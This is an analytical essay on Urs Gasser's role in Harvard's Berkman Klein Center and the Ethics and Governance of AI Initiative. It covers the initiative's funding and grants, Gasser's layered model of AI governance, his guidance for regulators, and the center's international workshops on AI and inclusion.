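# Urs Gasser and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Berkman Klein

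## Gasser's post at Harvard and the start of the initiative, 2009 to 2017

Urs Gasser is a Swiss legal scholar who studies information law, the rules on how people create, share and are held responsible for information. He was executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard University from 2009 to 2021, and from 2017 he co-led the Harvard side of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The initiative was a research program and grant fund that Berkman Klein ran with the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary technology laboratory, from 2017 to 2022. It covered AI governance, the laws, standards, norms and institutions that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Gasser is now a professor at the Technical University of Munich.

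Charles Nesson and Jonathan Zittrain founded the center at Harvard Law School in 1997 as a small research unit on cyberspace law. It grew into a university-wide body of faculty, fellows, programmers and staff. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* describes research on privacy, online speech, cybersecurity and internet governance, along with tools such as Media Cloud, a platform for analyzing digital media, and Lumen, a public database of requests to remove online material. The center also houses the Cyberlaw Clinic, where Harvard law students work on real cases.

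The executive director carries out the decisions of a board of directors, most of whom are professors. When Zittrain became chair of the board in July 2014, Harvard Law School's *Berkman Center announces leadership transition* called it the center's principal governing body, with the final say on money, research, personnel and strategy, and described Gasser as "leading implementation of the vision and objectives set forth by the Board." Gasser also sat on the board, so he helped make the decisions he carried out. His was one of sixteen seats by December 2018, according to the list Berkman Klein Center (2018) published when Martha Minow joined. Credit is hard to assign under this arrangement because Gasser managed much of the center's work in those twelve years without doing it himself.

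### Information law and *Interop*

Gasser earned a law degree in 1997 and a doctorate in 2001 from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. Harvard Law School's *Urs Gasser joins Berkman Center as new executive director* mentions his national prize for the best doctoral thesis in law and his award-winning German-language book on responsibility for information as a legal problem. He came to Harvard in 2002 for a master's degree and stayed until 2004 as a research fellow. According to the Berkman Center (now Berkman Klein), he studied how the legal frameworks of different countries and regions would support or hinder global media services.

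He then returned to St. Gallen as a professor and directed its Research Center for Information Law. From 2005 he was also a faculty fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center. When the center welcomed him as executive director in 2009, it said he had averaged more than one trip a month to Cambridge for a long stretch. He succeeded John Palfrey, with whom he had just published *Born Digital* (2008), a book on the first generation to grow up online. In May 2013 Harvard Law School also made him a professor of practice (Ashar, *Gasser appointed professor of practice*, 2013).

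*Interop*, which Palfrey and Gasser published in 2012, is the book that matters most for the later work on AI. It grew out of a joint project between teams at St. Gallen and Harvard, and Legal Anthology's *Solving for Interop* traces some of the book's core ideas to what it calls the St. Gallen approach to information law. "Interop" is short for interoperability, which is roughly the ability to pass information between systems in a form that the receiving system can use. Palfrey and Gasser divide interoperability into four layers rather than give it a single definition.

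The lowest layer is technological and concerns whether the systems can connect at all. The next layer is data. If a phone receives an e-mail attachment but can't open it, the connection is useless. The third layer is human, since the people at either end have to understand each other and be willing to work together. The highest layer is institutional, and law is the main example. Two companies in different countries that want to collaborate need a common understanding of contract law, but not identical legal systems.

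Palfrey and Gasser argue for an optimal level of interoperability, which differs from case to case, rather than the maximum. Tightly connected systems spread failures as well as benefits (the 2008 financial crisis is one of their examples), expose personal data, reduce diversity and can lock everyone into an old technology. American railroad companies, for example, agreed on the gauge of the track and a few other specifications but kept their own trains, staffing practices and rules on freight. On how to reach the optimal level, Palfrey and Gasser observe that European lawmakers have tended to regulate in advance, while American ones have waited for the market and corrected it afterwards. They see a growing role for mixed approaches in which public and private actors work together. They also argue that complex systems tend to be fragile at the interfaces between layers, where technology meets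 people and institutions.

Gasser and Palfrey applied the idea to law in a separate chapter on legal interoperability. An article published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, defines legal interoperability as "making legal norms work together across jurisdictions." A similar question later arose for AI, namely how dozens of countries might govern the same systems without passing the same statute. Gasser used layers again in the model of AI governance that he published with Virgilio Almeida in 2017.

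Technology Liberation Front's *What Is “Optimal Interoperability”?* (2012), a review published soon after the book came out, complained that the book says little about which remedies a state might impose. It also asked why anyone should assume that regulators know enough to find the optimum or to forecast what markets and consumers will need. This criticism seems right as far as it goes, since the theory gives a regulator a list of things to weigh and a process for weighing them, but no way to measure the answer. Gasser conceded something close to this in *Interop* (2012), a blog post on the book's release. Citing the review in *Nature*, he wrote that there was still a long way to go before anyone could give final answers, and he offered the book as an analytical framework.

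### The fund and its money

The question of what regulators can know came up again in a different form five years later, in April 2017, when Berkman Klein and the Media Lab wrote a joint proposal for their AI work. The proposal described two problems about who knows what. The first was a disconnect between people who design AI systems and people who understand their social, ethical and legal consequences. The second was an information asymmetry between a small group of AI experts and the very large population that their systems affect. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab proposed to address these problems through research, teaching, meetings and advice to decision-makers.

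The money came first. On January 10, 2017 a group of donors announced a $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with the Media Lab and Berkman Klein as its "anchor institutions," the two bodies that would host the work. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) breaks the sum down:

- $10 million from Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn
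- $10 million from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam
- $5 million from the Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts
- $1 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation
- $1 million from Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group

The Miami Foundation held and administered the money. It later hired the consultancy Caribou Digital to evaluate the initiative, and the resulting 2022 report, by Etulain, Barry and Horváth, gives the total as $26 million. The report lists the same sums as the earlier list for Hoffman, Knight, Hewlett and Omidyar, though it names Luminate, an organization that the Omidyar Group founded, in place of Omidyar Network. It omits Pallotta, whose $1 million is exactly the difference between the two totals, and does not record whether the pledge lapsed or the money went elsewhere.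 Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* still included Pallotta among the contributors in July 2017. The safer figure for what the initiative had to spend is $26 million, since the evaluators worked from The Miami Foundation's own documents.

The donors had planned a small governing board, made up of Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight and the two anchor institutions, to distribute the awards. The evaluators describe a larger steering committee, dating from October 2017, with 18 members, six of whom could vote. The committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, who according to VentureBeat's *Tim Hwang* had spent the previous two years leading work on AI and machine learning for Google's public policy arm. Hwang coordinated the choice of projects with Berkman Klein and the Media Lab and oversaw all the grants, which came in three kinds.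 According to the evaluators, the initiative was meant to have a "Silicon Valley mindset," making decisions quickly and without much formal procedure.

| Kind of grant | Recipients | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | Berkman Klein (2017–2019) and the Media Lab (2017–2018) | 5 | $14,482,436 |
| Network grants | Organizations that Hwang or the anchor institutions already knew of | 29 | $8,093,448 |
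| Challenge Fund | Winners of an open call in 2019 on AI and the news | 7 | $750,000 |

The grants total $23,325,884, spread over 39 grantees. Berkman Klein received $8,314,773 over three years and the Media Lab $6,167,663 over two, so the two anchor institutions received 62 percent of the total. The largest grant to anyone else was $750,000, for The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology. Five other Harvard units received about $1.3 million altogether. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* reports that $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million, in July 2017, went to the two anchor institutions.

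The two anchor institutions helped choose the fund's grantees and were also its largest grantees. This arrangement was not hidden, and a fund with two anchor institutions will naturally spend most of its money on them. Only the Challenge Fund, about 3 percent of the money, was open to any applicant. The size of Berkman Klein's grant therefore shows that the donors trusted the center, not that its AI work had beaten rival proposals.

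The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative called itself a "hybrid research effort and philanthropic fund" and aimed to make automated systems consistent with fairness, human autonomy and justice. It concentrated on near-term uses of AI, including in criminal justice, online information and autonomous vehicles. In February 2017, Gasser explained in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI,'" meaning human-like intelligence, than on algorithms and autonomous systems that were already affecting people.

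### Who led what

That interview is one of the few places where Gasser speaks for the initiative in its first months. At the launch, Zittrain spoke publicly for Harvard and Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, for MIT. The donors' release and MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* both quote the two men and do not mention Gasser. Zittrain was a natural choice to speak because he was the center's faculty director and chaired its board.

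The plainest statement of Gasser's role is *Urs Gasser*, his speaker biography for Privacy Conference 2018. It describes him as co-leading the initiative at Berkman Klein, in collaboration with the Media Lab, with a particular interest in global governance, human autonomy and inclusion. Because speakers usually write or at least approve such biographies, it is good evidence of his position and interests, but much weaker evidence of how much of the work he did. It does not name the other leader or leaders, though Zittrain is the obvious candidate on the Harvard side.

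Below that level the center split its work by subject. The annual report for 2017–2018 sets out four strands:

- Algorithms and Justice studied how government bodies use automated tools in their decisions, above all in criminal courts. The report gives the lead to the Cyberlaw Clinic, whose managing director was Christopher Bavitz, a Harvard law professor and fellow board member.
- Media and Information Quality built tools and ran studies on how automation changes what people read and share. Part of this was a visit to Facebook in January 2018 to look at content moderation, under a program that Zittrain led.
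- Autonomous Vehicles produced introductory papers for regulators, which a fellow, Aida Joaquin, wrote with researchers at the center.
- AI and Global Governance, which the center later called Global Governance and Inclusion, advised policymakers around the world and drew on the Network of Centers, an association of internet research centers launched at Harvard in 2012. The report credits this strand to "the AI team" and names no leader.

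The last strand closely matches the interests in Gasser's biography, and the report lists the layered model among its products. It is reasonable to connect him with that strand, but the connection is an inference from comparing the two documents. Gasser appears only once in the report's account of the AI work, as one of eleven people from Harvard and MIT who signed an open letter to the Massachusetts legislature in November 2017. The letter concerned risk assessment tools in criminal justice, software that estimates, for instance, how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Bavitz, Zittrain and Ito also signed. A few pages later, the report does identify Gasser as a leader, calling him principal investigator of a project on harmful speech online that was separate from the initiative.

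Gasser's role in the initiative is also unclear from later accounts. The evaluators interviewed Zittrain, Ito and Hwang, and the body of their report does not mention Gasser. When he left Harvard, the tributes in Berkman Klein Center's *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic* (2021) praised his work on interoperability, on young people and digital media, and on the Network of Centers, but did not mention the AI initiative.

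This is weak evidence, because a farewell notice is not a full review of someone's work and managers seldom get credit for research programs that run smoothly. Etulain and colleagues also found that the initiative's structure did not produce sustained collaboration between Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, so the Harvard side must have needed a good deal of its own direction. Gasser was charged with carrying out the board's decisions, so he would have had much of the responsibility for spending the center's $8.3 million on staff, meetings and publications.

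## Gasser's writing on how to govern AI, 2017 to 2019

Gasser's ideas about AI are easier to trace than his management of the initiative, because he published them under his own name, usually with one or two co-authors. Between June 2017 and April 2019 he wrote an essay on AI and the law, an article proposing the layered model, a guide for regulators and a paper on professional norms. The Berkman Klein Center lists the essay, the article and the paper among the products of its project on global governance and inclusion, and names only Gasser and Sandra Cortesi as the project's team. This is stronger evidence of his role in that work than the interests listed in his speaker biography.

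Gasser chose to write about AI that was already in use. In February 2017 he told The Harvard Crimson that the center was less focused on "Big AI." He was worried that judges and banks might be using algorithms that treated minorities unfairly, and that AI on social media might be promoting fake news in ways that changed democracy. The choice was reasonable, since courts were already using algorithms to help set bail and nobody had built a machine with human-like intelligence. But it meant that he wrote little in these years about the risks of much more capable systems. By 2023 governments were discussing those risks in the Bletchley Declaration on the most advanced models. Gasser includes the declaration among the main international initiatives in a later book chapter, *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*.

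In *AI and the Law* (June 2017), Gasser dismissed "superhuman killer robots" and focused on the narrower tools that schools, homes and hospitals were adopting. He advised lawmakers to treat AI as a collection of techniques, such as speech recognition, computer vision and robotics, with a growing range of uses. Some legal questions, such as liability for self-driving car crashes, would be specific to one application, while others, such as privacy, would come up in almost all of them. Gasser expected a complex set of rules that differed by sector and country.

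He also thought regulators would have to keep learning because of the information asymmetry that the initiative's proposal had described two months earlier. He suggested starting with approaches such as "regulation 2.0," in which regulators use real-time data to hold companies to account. He left open how these sector rules would fit with technical standards and ethical codes.

### The layered model

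*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) is a five-page article in the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. Virgilio Almeida is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil and was then a faculty associate at Berkman Klein. He and Gasser observed that people usually discussed AI policy as a list of issues, such as bias, weapons, safety, privacy and jobs. They wanted to identify three structural problems behind these issues and derive a requirement for the design of AI governance from each.

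One problem is again information asymmetry. Few people other than experts understand AI, so a governance system needs ways to spread that understanding. Another problem is that people disagree on values. They weigh AI's benefits and risks differently, so companies, governments and citizens need places where they can compare these and look for agreement. Where countries still differ, their frameworks should be able to work together, and Gasser and Almeida cite *Interop* on this point.

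The remaining problem is that the tools of government do not fit the technology. Even if everyone understood AI and agreed on what they wanted from it, lawmakers would find it hard to choose effective and legitimate means while so much was uncertain. Gasser and Almeida's general conclusion supplies a design requirement for this problem, though they do not give one separately. They want to move from a state that simply issues commands to arrangements in which governments, companies and others share responsibility.

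To organize such arrangements, they borrowed the idea of modularity from engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules so that they don't have to analyze every connection at once. Layering is a form of modularity that stacks the modules. The best-known example is the Open Systems Interconnection model of the late 1970s, which divides communication between computers into layers. Someone who writes an e-mail program doesn't need to know whether the message will travel by cable or radio, because lower layers handle that.

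The model has three layers between AI applications and society. From the bottom up, they are:

- The technical layer, which consists of algorithms and data. Its instruments include five principles for accountable algorithms (responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness), a proposed social impact statement, and rules for handling data that guard against discrimination.
- The ethical layer, which holds high-level principles for every kind of AI. Gasser and Almeida suggest drawing these from human rights and from the general principles of the IEEE, an engineers' association.
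- The social and legal layer, where governments and others create institutions and assign responsibility for regulation. The example is a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer for a body that would define AI, exempt some research from strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and set up a certification process.

Gasser and Almeida also suggested that people could work on standards and principles for algorithms in the near term, and that nation-states could legislate for mature applications in the medium and long term. They reasoned that AI was still developing and that regulating any industry ahead of time is difficult. Existing law, above all human rights law, would apply throughout.

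The article's main example is an AI application that analyzes an insurer's data and charges one group of people higher premiums because of variables such as gender or age. Gasser and Almeida place this case in the ethical layer and conclude that the application violates the principle of equal or fair treatment. They do not apply the other two layers to the case, but the example can be extended to them. In the technical layer, an auditor could find out which variables raised the premiums and whether the system was using something like occupation as a stand-in for gender. In the social and legal layer, a legislature could decide which variables insurers may use, and a regulator could demand the audit and punish violations.

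Insurers charge by age because age often predicts claims, and many people find it fair that a teenage driver pays more. Gasser and Almeida's list of grounds on which data practices should not discriminate includes gender but not age. Whether pricing by age is ethical is therefore open to dispute. This is the problem of agreeing on values that they describe, and they don't explain who would settle the dispute. If a legislature banned pricing by gender but allowed it by age, the legal layer would override the ethical one.

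### What passes between the layers

In a computer network, each layer has a defined interface that specifies what it receives from the layer below and what it provides to the layer above, so engineers can replace one layer without rebuilding the rest. Gasser and Almeida call their layers "interacting" and suggest that principles from the technical and ethical layers can be a starting point for legal norms in the layer above. But they don't specify what form a principle must take before a legislator can use it, or how a statute becomes a requirement that an engineer can test.

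The layers also overlap more than modularity allows. Fairness, for example, is one of the principles for algorithms, the subject of the ethical layer's example, and a concern of existing discrimination law. The article's closest example of a rule passing from a higher layer to a lower one is the EU's data protection regulation, which Gasser and Almeida say provides a limited "right to explanation" of automated decisions. They cite a paper by Sandra Wachter and two colleagues for this, but the paper's title states that the regulation contains no such right.

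Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, made a similar criticism of layered models in general, citing Gasser and Almeida's among others. They find it unclear how the layers interact in practice and how anyone can assess compliance across them. Their alternative has five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. In the insurer's case, a law would require fair premiums, a standard would define fairness, a procedure would set out how to test for it, a tool would run the test and a certifier would confirm the result. Each layer produces what the next one needs. But the scheme starts with the law, so it leaves little room for debate over what counts as fair. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) also links legal requirements to enforceable constraints on the system itself, and it gives review boards and affected groups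 a part in oversight.

The best reply to this criticism is that Gasser and Almeida claimed only to offer a "helpful heuristic" and a framework for thinking, and a heuristic doesn't need interfaces defined as precisely as those in engineering. The reply is fair, but it means a regulator can use the model only to see which kinds of instrument exist and which are missing, not to check whether those instruments together protect the person buying insurance.

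Others have used the model loosely. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) cites it for the idea that each layer is a different kind of requirement with its own logic, then builds its own scheme for organizations out of an environmental layer, an organizational layer and the AI system. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) credits Gasser and Almeida with a list of layers numbered up to four, including a "responsibility layer" and a "public policy layer" that do not appear in the 2017 article. These citations are decent evidence that the idea of layers spread, but not that anyone used this particular model to govern an AI system.

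Sabbah and Uziel (2026) proposed a rival scheme in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, published that February in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. They adapted the layers that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler used for the internet in 2000. Their infrastructure layer holds chips, data centers and the energy to run them. The logical layer holds models, software and protocols, and the social layer holds applications and the people and institutions that use them. Sabbah and Uziel mention that Gasser includes an ethical layer and call the other models valuable, but they think theirs is closer to how companies and other AI actors see their own work.

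Gasser and Almeida sort kinds of rules, while Sabbah and Uziel sort the activities that rules apply to. But comparing the two schemes exposes a gap in the older one. Gasser and Almeida write that hardware is always part of AI, yet their technical layer contains only algorithms and data. Advanced chips have since become an important point of control, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* gives tracking high-end chips as a leading example of AI policy.

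Sabbah and Uziel have trouble separating their own layers. AI agents, which carry out series of tasks on their own, belong to both the logical and the social layer. A rule about fair outcomes in the social layer may also force a developer to change the training data in the logical one. Sabbah and Uziel suggest treating such cases as "verticals" that cut across the layers. The insurance example would probably need a vertical too.

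### The forecast after nine years

Gasser and Almeida wrote about what people "could" do rather than what would happen, but read as a forecast, the first part of their sequence was largely accurate. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles on AI in 2019, with some involvement from Berkman Klein. Gasser later described several hundred initiatives on ethical principles, followed by hundreds of legislative and regulatory ones. The EU AI Act came five years after the OECD principles, and Gasser (2024), in *Governing AI With Intelligence*, called it the most comprehensive of the legislative projects.

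That order alone is weak support for the model, because on almost any subject people can write non-binding principles faster than they can pass laws. Better support comes from the international lawyer Thomas Burri, who examined the origins of the act in a chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. He found that ethical frameworks had directly influenced the European Commission's proposal, which is the movement from the ethical to the legal layer that Gasser and Almeida had described. Burri also found that international law played only a marginal role.

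Some details turned out differently. The most comprehensive law came from the EU, not a nation-state. Much of it concerns applications, as Gasser and Almeida expected. According to Agarwal and Nene, the law bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and puts strict duties on others, for example in healthcare and employment. But it also has rules for the general models on which companies build many applications.

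The global part of the forecast has not come true. Gasser and Almeida suggested that, without an international legal framework for AI, a global oversight body could look after shared principles and emerging norms. It might be a multistakeholder committee of governments, companies and civil society. The Council of Europe now has a treaty on AI, and the UN has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but none of these is the single oversight body they described. UN Secretary-General António Guterres is still calling for global governance of AI, which suggests that no such body exists.

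People disagree about whether there should be one. Sabbah and Uziel argue that the UN is too slow for such a fast-moving field and that large-scale UN action could give undemocratic states too much weight. Gasser came to describe AI governance as polycentric, meaning it has many centers of decision-making and no final authority, and he expected it to stay that way for the foreseeable future.

### A guide for regulators

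By July 2018, Gasser had given up on a single framework, at least for the time being. Gasser, Budish and Ashar wrote *Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance* (2018) for the ITU as members of the initiative, and the ITU released it as a draft for comment. They compared the layered model to a library in which "we know where the books would go" but many are still unwritten. A comprehensive framework seemed unrealistic to them for three reasons. There was little solid evidence about AI's effects on society. Researchers were still working out which questions to ask, such as how much error people would accept from software that polices online speech. And fields such as medicine and transport already had their own rules, which any new framework would have to fit.

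They therefore offered regulators a set of tools for four practical concerns. Most of their examples come from earlier digital policy.

| Concern | Main advice | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Companies know far more about AI than governments do | Hire experts for short terms and consult outsiders regularly | Germany's commission of politicians and technical experts on internet policy, 2010–2013 |
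| Governments can't solve the problems alone | Involve companies, civil society and the public | Brazil's online consultation on its internet rights law, 2009–2010 |
| Less connected places fall further behind | Pay for networks, support start-ups and train people | Brazil's 2012 auction of mobile spectrum, which obliged the winners to cover rural areas |
| Firms with large datasets shut out rivals | Try out rules on a small scale, share data and set technical standards | Hong Kong's "sandbox," where firms piloted nearly 30 financial products without meeting every rule |

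The three terms in the subtitle, "interfaces, infrastructures, and institutions," roughly describe the tools. Interfaces are the regular channels between regulators and outside experts. Infrastructures include broadband, electricity and cloud computing. Institutions range from new government posts to university research centers.

The module is far more practical than the 2017 article. A government that can't match Google's salaries, for instance, can still offer engineers a short "tour of duty," and Gasser and colleagues point to US programs that do so. The module's weakness is its evidence. They often report that a government tried a tool, but not what came of it. The number of pilots in Hong Kong's sandbox shows how much firms used it, but not whether their customers were well protected. They do mention some failures, such as India's 2016 spectrum auction, in which the government set its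 prices too high and had trouble selling.

Gasser and colleagues recommend principles over rules because rules go out of date. A law might require vehicles to follow "at a safe distance," for example, instead of at a minimum of 200 feet. This advice also depends heavily on their advice to hire or consult experts, because someone has to decide what distance was safe for a particular self-driving car, and regulators lack the technical knowledge to do so. A regulator without those experts could end up relying on the manufacturer's judgment. Gasser and colleagues concede that some of their tools contradict each other, and attribute this to the tradeoffs involved in governing.

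### Professional norms

In a paper from April 2019, Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt, a colleague at Berkman Klein, examined professional norms among the people who build AI. Such norms are the standards that members of an occupation expect of one another, such as a doctor's duty to keep a patient's secrets. The paper became chapter 7 of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (2019) quotes, Gasser and Schmitt concede that these norms can play only a limited role and are "certainly not sufficient." They are interested in them because norms can grow from the bottom up and form "a reservoir of contextual norms" on which various ways of holding people accountable could draw.

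If engineers who build medical software came to expect each other to record where their training data came from, a hospital could write that practice into its contracts, and a court could treat failure to follow it as negligence. Such professional norms would add to the layered model, whose ethical layer contains only principles broad enough for every kind of AI. Because these norms are already specific, lawmakers would have less work to do to turn them into law.

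Unlike doctors, AI developers generally need no license, so no professional body can revoke one. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Rob Reich contrasts AI with biomedical research, where scientists must go through a review board. He argues that company codes of conduct achieve little unless they become norms for the whole industry, because bad practices continue at other companies. Sharma (2025), in a law review article, blames AI's harms on engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or "are told not to." Professional norms could help the engineers who don't know how, but those whose employers tell them not to would also need legal protection.

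## The global governance and inclusion track, 2017 to 2019

Berkman Klein's global governance and inclusion track, which produced most of Gasser's early writing on AI, also held meetings abroad and advised governments. The center organized the track around three questions that, according to the Berkman Klein Center, had emerged from its conversations with national and international policymakers:

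- How can technologists and policymakers narrow the information asymmetry between them?
- Which tools of governance are available for AI, including those that countries have used on earlier global problems?
- How can universities help create a forum that informs the debate on global AI governance?

Gasser's writing mostly addressed the first two questions. The ITU module, for instance, is largely a collection of tools that governments had already tried on the internet. The center answered the third by inviting people to meetings. Its *Embracing AI for the Social Good* (2018) describes the start of the track as a "listening tour," in which policymakers and others from several regions explained the problems of AI governance in their own societies. Berkman Klein held the first of these meetings within six months of the fund's launch. It could move quickly partly because it already belonged to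 an international network of similar centers, which Gasser had helped build.

### The Network of Centers

From December 6 to 8, 2012, the Berkman Center and seven co-organizers from around the world held a symposium at Harvard Law School for research centers that study the internet and society. Centers from 22 countries took part and launched the network. Harvard Gazette's *HLS symposium marks launch of global network of interdisciplinary centers* reports that Gasser led the event and that many participants had worked together informally for years. He was also his center's liaison among the co-hosts, according to Berkman Center's *Symposium on Internet-Driven Developments* (2012). These accounts are better evidence of a personal contribution than anything on his management of the AI initiative.

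Other centers took over coordination of the network from Berkman Klein. The Network of Centers' *Roadmap 2017-18* (2017) lists the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin as coordinator until 2014, followed by the Nexa Center in Turin until 2016 and then ITS Rio. Membership grew to 64 centers, then to more than 70 in 2017 and more than 80 by 2018.

The Network of Centers requires little of its members. When it welcomed eight new centers, it defined a full participant as an academic research center that works mainly on the internet and society. Each center sets its own research agenda and can raise its own money. A steering committee of directors makes decisions by "rough consensus," and the network takes no formal positions on policy. Members can exchange researchers, teach together, write joint case studies and hold "learning calls," in which people with similar expertise discuss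 something that none of them fully understands. For a joint study of search engines, social media and other online intermediaries, the centers shared what they knew in a series of these calls.

These loose terms probably helped the network grow, but they also limit what can be inferred from its size. A center could be one of the 80 without working on AI, and the network could not campaign for the layered model or any other scheme. It gave the track hosts, speakers and contacts.

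According to the 2017 roadmap, most of the network's activity had consisted of academics dealing with other academics. One remedy it proposes is a "rapid response mechanism." If a parliament was debating a bill, centers in other countries could quickly submit evidence from their own national experience of the harm similar measures might do. Its discussion of academics' role in policy quotes a 2016 paper that Gasser wrote with Amar Ashar and Robert Faris. The roadmap lists the ethics and governance of AI first among its suggested research topics and describes the Harvard and MIT project as an opportunity for members.

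The network has outlasted the AI initiative. The Datasphere Initiative, which joined the network later, names Armando Guio as the network's executive director. According to *Global Network of Internet & Society Centers*, a web page by a member of the network's leadership, the network now has an independent hub for the first time.

### The Rio symposium

The network's biggest contribution to the track was the Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion. ITS Rio and Berkman Klein held it on the network's behalf at the Museum of Tomorrow in Rio de Janeiro from November 8 to 10, 2017. ITS Rio's *Global Symposium* lists the initiative's fund, the Open Society Foundations, and the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian body that funds research in developing countries, as funders.

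The organizers worried that a few large companies and powerful countries controlled most AI, and that AI would make existing inequalities worse. They wanted participants to form partnerships and identify research questions and possible actions. The Berkman Klein Center's *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All* lists actions such as a human rights or regulatory framework for AI, wider access to data, and audits of algorithms.

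Berkman Klein Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018) reports over 170 participants from more than 40 countries. Another of the center's accounts gives about 170 people from "more than 20 nations," which is compatible with 40 but an odd way to put it, and the annual report for 2017–2018 gives almost 200 guests.

After the symposium, Berkman Klein wrote a framing document to inform IDRC's research agenda on AI and human development. It criticizes the usual idea of inclusion, which is to bring underrepresented groups into a conversation that other people started, because this leaves the groups themselves with the burden of "performing" inclusion. The groups it refers to are poor communities, women, young people, LGBTQ people, ethnic and racial groups, and people with disabilities. The document proposes self-determination as an alternative or an amendment. It says policymakers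 should enable these communities to drive the discussion and use of AI that affects them, which takes more than inviting them to global meetings or "throwing money" at their engineers.

A company that wants its health app to work for patients in rural areas might, under the usual idea of inclusion, collect their data and consult a few of them about the design. Under self-determination, the patients would help decide what the app should do and whether to build it at all. This standard is much more demanding, and the document has little on how communities would get that power from the companies and governments that now have it. Its main suggestions are to design research jointly with people in the Global South, form new partnerships and redistribute funding.

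The center also sorted the research questions from the symposium into a grid, with the stages in the life of an AI system (design, development, deployment and evaluation) on one side and ways to intervene, such as education, policymaking and building tools, on the other. The cell with the most questions combines design with basic definitions. Its questions include how AI's biases compare with human ones, and whether AI's focus on optimization is at odds with the "messiness of real life." The document attributes the large number of questions in this cell to "the academic bent of the audience." This was a weakness for a track meant to help policymakers, since a regulator can't do much with an open question about what inclusion means. Other questions were more practical, such as how to audit algorithms and set standards of fairness.

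Most of what followed the Rio meeting was more discussion. In December 2017, the network ran a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Geneva, with Gasser on the panel. An outside report, Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and inclusion*, confirms that the session presented takeaways from Rio. The Berkman Klein Center put the meeting's proceedings and a research agenda on a website, and gathered members of the network again at RightsCon, a human rights conference, in May 2018. The Humboldt Institute held a workshop in Berlin on AI systems that govern online communication, and the center says conversations in Rio inspired it. These follow-ups did not include the human rights framework or the algorithm audits that the organizers had mentioned, though those would have been a lot to expect from a three-day meeting.

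### Seoul, Beijing, Hong Kong and Bogotá

The smaller workshops produced more specific findings. The Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* began in Seoul on June 23, 2017, with 35 people from government, business, civil society and universities. The memo on the meeting lists Gasser as the contact. He already chaired the board of the workshop's co-host, the Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong research organization that Berkman Klein had incubated, and he had given a keynote at one of the Hub's earlier events on AI in Seoul.

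The most concrete finding in the memo comes from Tencent, a Chinese technology company with more than a hundred products that use AI. Tencent surveyed its employees, received over 3,000 responses, and found a large gap between those who understood AI and those who did not. This complicates the track's first question, which is based on the assumption that technologists are the ones who understand AI. If many people inside such a company don't understand it, a government needs to be careful about which of them it hires or consults.

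Participants also pointed out that Chinese and Japanese researchers who read English can use American work, but few American researchers can read work in Chinese or Japanese. They agreed that the world needed a framework or body for AI governance, an idea that also appears in the layered model published five months later.

The meetings in Beijing and Hong Kong dealt with how to measure AI's impact on society. Berkman Klein held the Beijing workshop on December 2, 2017 with Tsinghua University and the Media Lab. Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2018) observes in its account of the workshop that investment in AI was growing fast in both China and the United States, while AI's social impact remained "insufficiently examined." The first of its five takeaways from the Hong Kong meeting, which brought together 35 experts, is that people who want to understand AI's influence on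 society must shift from market metrics to impact metrics. The amount invested in medical AI, for example, does not show whether patients are healthier.

According to its annual report, the center then helped Tsinghua and the AI Index, a project connected with Stanford that tracks AI's progress, start a collaboration to develop shared measures of social impact for the two countries. This is the best example of the workshops leading to work by other institutions, although the collaboration was only beginning in 2018.

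Gasser continued the exchange with China at the Internet Governance Forum. The forum's *Social Responsibility and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) records that he moderated an "East-West dialogue" on December 18. The Chinese company Bytedance organized the session with the University of Zurich and a Chinese research academy.

Berkman Klein and the internet center of the Universidad del Rosario hosted a one-day workshop in Bogotá on Colombian perspectives on inclusion. Berkman Klein's list of the track's work includes the workshop under March 2018 but gives no further details.

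### Advice to governments and international bodies

Berkman Klein made larger claims about its advice in its *2018-2019 Annual Report*, where it wrote that the track's team "advised high-level policy-makers and influenced national AI strategies." It named German Chancellor Angela Merkel, the Canadian government, the ITU's annual symposium for regulators, and the UN's High-Level Committee on Programmes. It also said that team members gave expert guidance to the OECD group that proposed the 2019 AI principles.

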